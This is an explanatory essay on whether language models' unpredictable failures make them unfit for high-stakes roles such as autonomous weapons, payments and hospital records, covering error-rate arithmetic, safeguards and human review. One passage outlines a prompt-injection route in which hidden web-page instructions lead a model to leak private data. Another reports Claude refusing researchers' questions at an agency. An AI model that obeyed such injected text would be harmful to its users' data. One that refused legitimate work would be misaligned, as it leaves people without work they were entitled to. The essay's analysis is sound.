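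Monitoring can detect these changes, but an operator who counts only serious accidents won't see a problem until people have been hurt. Pan and colleagues recommend also recording cases where a person overrules the system, the system declines to act, or a safeguard blocks a dangerous action. These events are much more common than accidents, so an operator who tracks them can notice a problem earlier.

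## Whether failures on simple tasks show that a model is unfit for high-stakes roles

Testing alone can rarely prove that a language model is safe enough for a role in which one mistake can kill, so people also use other evidence to judge whether a model is fit for such a role, including its failures on simple tasks. A popular argument is that if a model ruins a photograph, nobody should trust it with anything important. A more careful version of the argument has four premises.

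1. The model fails at some tasks that most people find easy.
2. Its developers and users can't reliably predict which tasks it will fail.
3. The role tolerates very few failures.
4. No safeguard reliably catches the failures before they do harm.

If all four are true, the model should not hold the role.

Failing at simple tasks doesn't by itself show that a model is unfit for high-stakes roles. People rightly rely on a pocket calculator for arithmetic even though it can't edit a photograph at all. If a model's success at mathematics is poor evidence that it can recolour a T-shirt, its failure to recolour one is also poor evidence about its mathematics.

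In the careful version of the argument, failures on simple tasks show only that the model's abilities are uneven, so its best work can't replace evidence about the role itself. They don't show how often the model would fail in that role, and the rate could turn out to be low.

Under this argument, therefore, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to use the model. That is reasonable where a mistake is irreversible, but it would be excessive for a tool that suggests email subject lines.

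### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Kyle Kingsbury, who described the T-shirt and the bathroom, defends a broad form of this conclusion. He starts from the programmer Simon Willison's warning that if a model reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send messages to the outside world, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page and get the model to leak the data. Kingsbury thinks giving a model destructive power is unsafe even without an attacker, because the model can misread a plain request from its owner. For now, he says, people must supervise language models and must not let them take actions whose results nobody can accept or undo, though he allows that models may one day be predictable enough for this to change. His rule still permits many uses, such as drafts, suggestions and code that a programmer can discard.

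Anthropic took a similar view of fully autonomous weapons in February 2026, while negotiating with the Pentagon over the terms for using Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power these weapons, which he defined as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. He added that the guardrails such weapons need don't exist yet. Shortly afterwards he told CBS that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that remains technically unsolved, according to a transcript in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*.

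Amodei wrote that these weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not reject them in principle. He also wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making them more reliable. His other objection, to mass surveillance of Americans, was mainly about democratic values and would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

The statement gives no failure rate and describes no test of a weapon, so it is only an informed judgment. Anthropic was risking a contract worth roughly $200 million, which makes the judgment harder to dismiss as salesmanship, though a reputation for caution also has commercial value. Amodei also lists work that Claude was already doing for national security agencies, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Mistakes in that work can kill people too, so Anthropic's limit depended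 on whether a person makes the final decision, and not only on the stakes.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argues that the acceptable degree of autonomy depends on the risk. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two of his examples. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might be unable to tell what to aim at, and Michael considers an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space, against something already attacking. In the other, a laser automatically shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Michael says that Anthropic offered exceptions for cases like these, but that he insisted on "all lawful use" because he couldn't foresee every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

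His examples are good objections to a blanket ban. When nobody can react in time, leaving the decision to a person may mean doing nothing, which could also be disastrous. But both examples involve a narrow task in a place where most objects that fit the description are hostile. Neither shows that a general-purpose language model should identify the targets. Permission for all lawful uses could also cover much harder tasks, such as choosing between people in a crowded street.

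Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects to autonomous weapons on several grounds, only some of which concern reliability. The organisation expects these weapons to struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they can't understand subtle signs of a person's intentions. Better systems could in principle prove that prediction wrong. The organisation's concern about accountability would remain, because reducing the number of wrongful deaths doesn't settle who is responsible for those that still occur.

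Human Rights Watch also warns that biased systems could do disproportionate harm to people of colour, women and people with disabilities. An overall error rate can hide such disparities. If a system misidentifies 0.5% of people in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and 5.5% of everyone else, its overall error rate is 1%.

The later court cases raised a different kind of unreliability. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A California court ruled for the company on one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The appeals court found it reasonable for the government to fear that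 people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and has challenged the ruling.

The appeals court case shows why a test for a model that would control a weapon must count refusals as well as wrong actions, though the court was not deciding whether Claude could safely control one. A model is right to decline to interpret a missing X-ray, but a missile defence system that stops at the wrong moment has no safe state to return to.

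### Evidence from a different system

Much of the evidence that models fail at simple tasks comes from image editing, but nobody proposes using image editors to control weapons or run hospital wards. When ChatGPT turns a blue shirt grey, the fault may lie in a component that a system for reading patients' notes doesn't contain. Defenders of a model can fairly ask for evidence of failures in the system that someone plans to use.

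Language models' failures on simple tasks are easy to find. Models have advised people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to the car wash, miscounted short strings of digits and corrupted documents they should have left alone. A hospital that wants a model to reorganise patient records should take the document tests seriously, since the task is similar and the model may be the same, but it has much less reason to worry about the T-shirt example.

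By the same standard, language models' mistakes, such as miscounting letters, are little evidence of how well many weapons already in service work. Heather Roff, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses and the main author of the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI ethics, told WBUR that many American missiles recognise their targets automatically. Some find and lock on to the signature of an enemy radar. People choose the type of target and the weapon in advance, and the software compares what its sensors detect with what it has learned to look for.

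The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. This definition covers some of these missiles. Roff finds the line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons unclear, and doubts that any military wants a system that launches itself and goes to war. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also describes disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Amodei's claim is easier to assess because he specifies both the role and the component he considers unreliable, a frontier AI system.

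### Predicting where a model will fail

People often decide where to use a model by generalising from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this habit in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how seeing a right or wrong answer changed people's expectations about other questions. People generalised consistently enough for software to predict their judgments, but the models' abilities often followed a different pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

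A stronger model can give its users wrong answers at a higher rate because they trust it with more questions. Suppose people use a model only for questions they feel sure it can answer. They trust a weak model with 100 questions, and it gets 95 right. A strong model impresses them more, so they trust it with 1,000, and it gets 900 right. The strong model does far more useful work, but its users get wrong answers 10% of the time instead of 5%. People can also trust a model too little, avoiding it for work it does reliably because they once saw it ruin a picture.

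Another 2024 study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, was published in *Nature*. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several families of models to see whether any level of difficulty was low enough for users to safely stop worrying about errors. Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger and more heavily trained models made errors at every level of difficulty, including the easiest, and people couldn't be relied on to notice them at any level. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

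Those models are now obsolete, and their scores don't indicate the error rates of current ones. Searching for a safe range is still a good test. In Sato's results, GPT-5.2 failed on a string of five digits, which suggests that such a range could still be very small in January 2026, at least for a model working without tools.

An operator with a narrow role in mind doesn't need to generalise from puzzles. For example, a hospital that wants a model to extract drug doses from discharge letters can run it on thousands of its own letters and count the errors. This is the best objection to the argument, because it replaces a guess about predictability with a measurement. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of letter, the hospital can send those letters to a pharmacist.

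Rabanser and colleagues recommend something similar for agents. An organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated pilot into real use. They also warn that people who treat reliability as sufficient, not just necessary, could use good scores to justify deploying a system too early.

The objection holds only as far as the tests resemble the job. Extracting a dose is a narrow task, but managing a patient's medication is not, because the model may have to respond to symptoms, allergies and requests that nobody included in the test. Rare failures take many trials to rule out, and the inputs can change afterwards. In war, an enemy can change them deliberately. If it learns how a system recognises tanks, it can disguise its own or make something else look like one, and nobody can test a weapon against a trick the enemy has not yet invented.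 Roff adds that when a weapon is deployed for a long period, such as an underwater vehicle on a month-long mission, its operators need to know that its behaviour won't change along the way.

Someone also has to test the system and keep monitoring it. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300. But the office that helps manage education on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, which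 makes it less likely that project teams will get expert help.

### The same error rate in two roles

How many failures are acceptable in a role depends on how much harm each failure does and whether anyone can prevent that harm. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of its tasks in each of two jobs. In the first, it drafts letters, and an employee who reads every letter before it goes out catches 90% of the mistakes. Each one the employee misses costs $50 to fix. In the second, the model sends payments that nobody reviews and no bank can recall, and each mistake costs $100,000.

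| | Reviewed letters | Unreviewed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes by the model | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes that take effect | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of each | $50 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $500 | $10 million |

The model is equally accurate in both jobs, but its mistakes with payments cost the company 20,000 times as much. Having an employee review the payments would help, but if that employee also missed one mistake in ten, the company would still lose $1 million.

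Mistakes in the letters cost the company an average of five cents per letter. To match that average on unreviewed payments, the model could make only one mistake in 2 million payments. By the rule of three, showing that it met this target would take about 6 million trials without a failure. If each mistake killed someone instead of losing money, the same 1% error rate would mean 100 deaths.

Failures on simple tasks don't show how a model compares with the alternative, which is usually a person who also makes mistakes. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* reports that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian casualties by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis that attributed about half of the US-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan to misidentification. If a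 machine did make fewer of these mistakes, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

However, Work's figure is a share of casualties, not an error rate. It shows that misidentification matters, but not how often soldiers misidentify people or how often a machine would in the same conditions. A fair comparison needs both error rates, measured on the same kind of case. It also needs to cover the whole job, since a system could be better than soldiers at recognising vehicles but worse at recognising that someone is trying to surrender.

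People and models with equal error rates can still fail in different patterns. If 100 soldiers each misjudge 1% of situations for their own reasons, their mistakes will be scattered, whereas 100 drones running the same faulty model may all make the same mistake on the same day. But an engineer who finds the fault can correct every copy, while retraining 100 people takes longer and works less uniformly.

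A role that people already perform therefore allows for some failures, and a model doesn't have to be perfect to be fit for it. But the operator needs evidence that the model is at least as good as the people it would replace, including in the worst cases. That standard is easier for a machine to meet in Michael's missile example, because a person may have no realistic chance of success in 90 seconds.

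### Limits that software can enforce

Operators can also make a model's mistakes less harmful without making them rarer. They can separate an agent from live data or confine an image edit to a masked area. A hospital's prescribing software can reject a model's recommended dose if it exceeds a fixed maximum. These limits work even when the model doesn't follow instructions, so its unpredictability is much less of a problem.

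If the company's software in the payment example blocked every transfer above $1,000, the 100 mistakes could lose at most $100,000 instead of $10 million. Holding every payment for a day would also let staff cancel those they found to be wrong. The payments would then no longer be irreversible, which would remove most of Kingsbury's objection to them. Redesigning a role in this way is often easier than raising a model's accuracy by a factor of a thousand.

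Pentagon rules of this kind for software took effect on 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and give it the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

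These limits work only for harms that someone can describe precisely in advance. A program can reject a dose that is too high for any adult, but it may not detect that a permitted dose is wrong for a particular patient. It can also keep a weapon inside a set area and switch it off after an hour, but a fixed rule can't determine whether a man in that area is carrying a rifle or a shovel, or whether he is about to surrender. A person is the usual safeguard for decisions like these.

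### Assisting a person and replacing one

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between tools that assist a person, who reviews and approves the output before it takes effect, and systems that replace the person and act without review. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. This helps explain why programmers have adopted coding assistants so widely despite their mistakes.

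Whether a model is an assistant or an automated system depends on what the reviewer does. If the reviewer approves every suggestion without reading it, the system is automated, even though a person is still involved.

A near miss in spring 2026 shows how this can happen. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarises a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that the US military came close to boarding a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo, and that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

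The analyst didn't notice the error and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Commanders treated it like any other report. Boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation.

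The analyst and the commanders let the false claim through, but officials who re-examined the report caught it. The report's standard format probably made the early mistakes easier, because nothing about its appearance would have made commanders suspicious. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no single standard for checking AI-generated information. CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst used or what the cargo really was. One incident also can't show how often such checks fail.

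Justin Lynch, a defence specialist quoted by The Western Journal, points out that the chatbot was not an autonomous weapon or a tool designed for targeting, and that the analyst probably shouldn't have used it this way. That is a fair defence of purpose-built targeting systems. It also means that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the incident. The analyst used a general-purpose assistant in an armed operation although nobody had decided that it was reliable enough for that use.

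### Haste and overtrust

Review fails most obviously when people don't have time for it. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A reviewer who has to approve 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour shift gets about 29 seconds for each, even without breaks. The same pressure exists in less dangerous work. Human review became less common at the software company that set out to double its output with AI.

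People with enough time may still trust the model too much. In the 2023 experiment that Toner credits with the term "jagged", Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. This was the kind of problem they were paid to solve, so expertise alone doesn't protect a reviewer from a plausible wrong answer.

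Trusting a better model too much can cancel much of its benefit. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10% of cases and its reviewer misses one in ten of them, so 1% of cases end badly. A new model makes mistakes in only 1% of cases, but the reviewer now sees dozens of correct answers in a row, pays less attention and misses half of the mistakes. The share of cases that end badly falls only by half, to 0.5%, even though the new model makes a tenth as many mistakes.

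Reviewers can also reject good advice. Clinicians in the second Penda trial sometimes rejected sound warnings, and telling reviewers to be more sceptical could make such mistakes more common.

A reviewer is most useful with independent evidence, enough time to examine it and the authority to stop the action. An analyst provides a real check by comparing a chatbot's claim with the ship's manifest, but not by merely reading the chatbot's summary and finding it convincing. Operators can measure how well their reviewers do by slipping known errors into the model's output and counting how many they catch. An operator who counts human review as a safeguard without measuring it is assuming that reviewers will catch the model's errors, which the experiments give good reason to doubt.

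Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, told a conference that "appropriate human judgment" was necessary at every level, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He said the military was still conservative in its use of AI and developed targets mainly from intelligence reports, satellite images and other human-led work. But Human Rights Watch says a Pentagon memo in January apparently removed a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

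Outsiders have little evidence of how well human review works in practice. In February, an American strike in Iran hit a girls' school that the military had mistaken for a military target, killing more than 100 people. The military had used an AI targeting system in planning the strike. The United States has not released the findings of its investigation, so the public can't tell whether the mistake came from the system, from people misreading its output, or from something else.

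### How quickly models improve

Any judgment of a model's fitness for a role applies to one version at one time. Amodei's February 2026 statement was about "today", and several generations of models have followed the ones that failed in the 2024 studies. Developers can reasonably expect models to become acceptable for some roles they are unfit for now.

How soon a model could be fit for a high-stakes role depends on how far its error rate has to fall. In the payment example, the model would have to go from one mistake in 100 to one in 2 million, a 20,000-fold improvement. If its error rate halved every six months, that would take about seven years, plus the time needed to test each new version.

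Many useful roles are less demanding. At the same hypothetical pace, the model would go from one mistake in 100 to one in 1,000 in about 20 months. An operator could confirm the lower error rate with around 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, which is manageable for a task such as extracting doses from letters.
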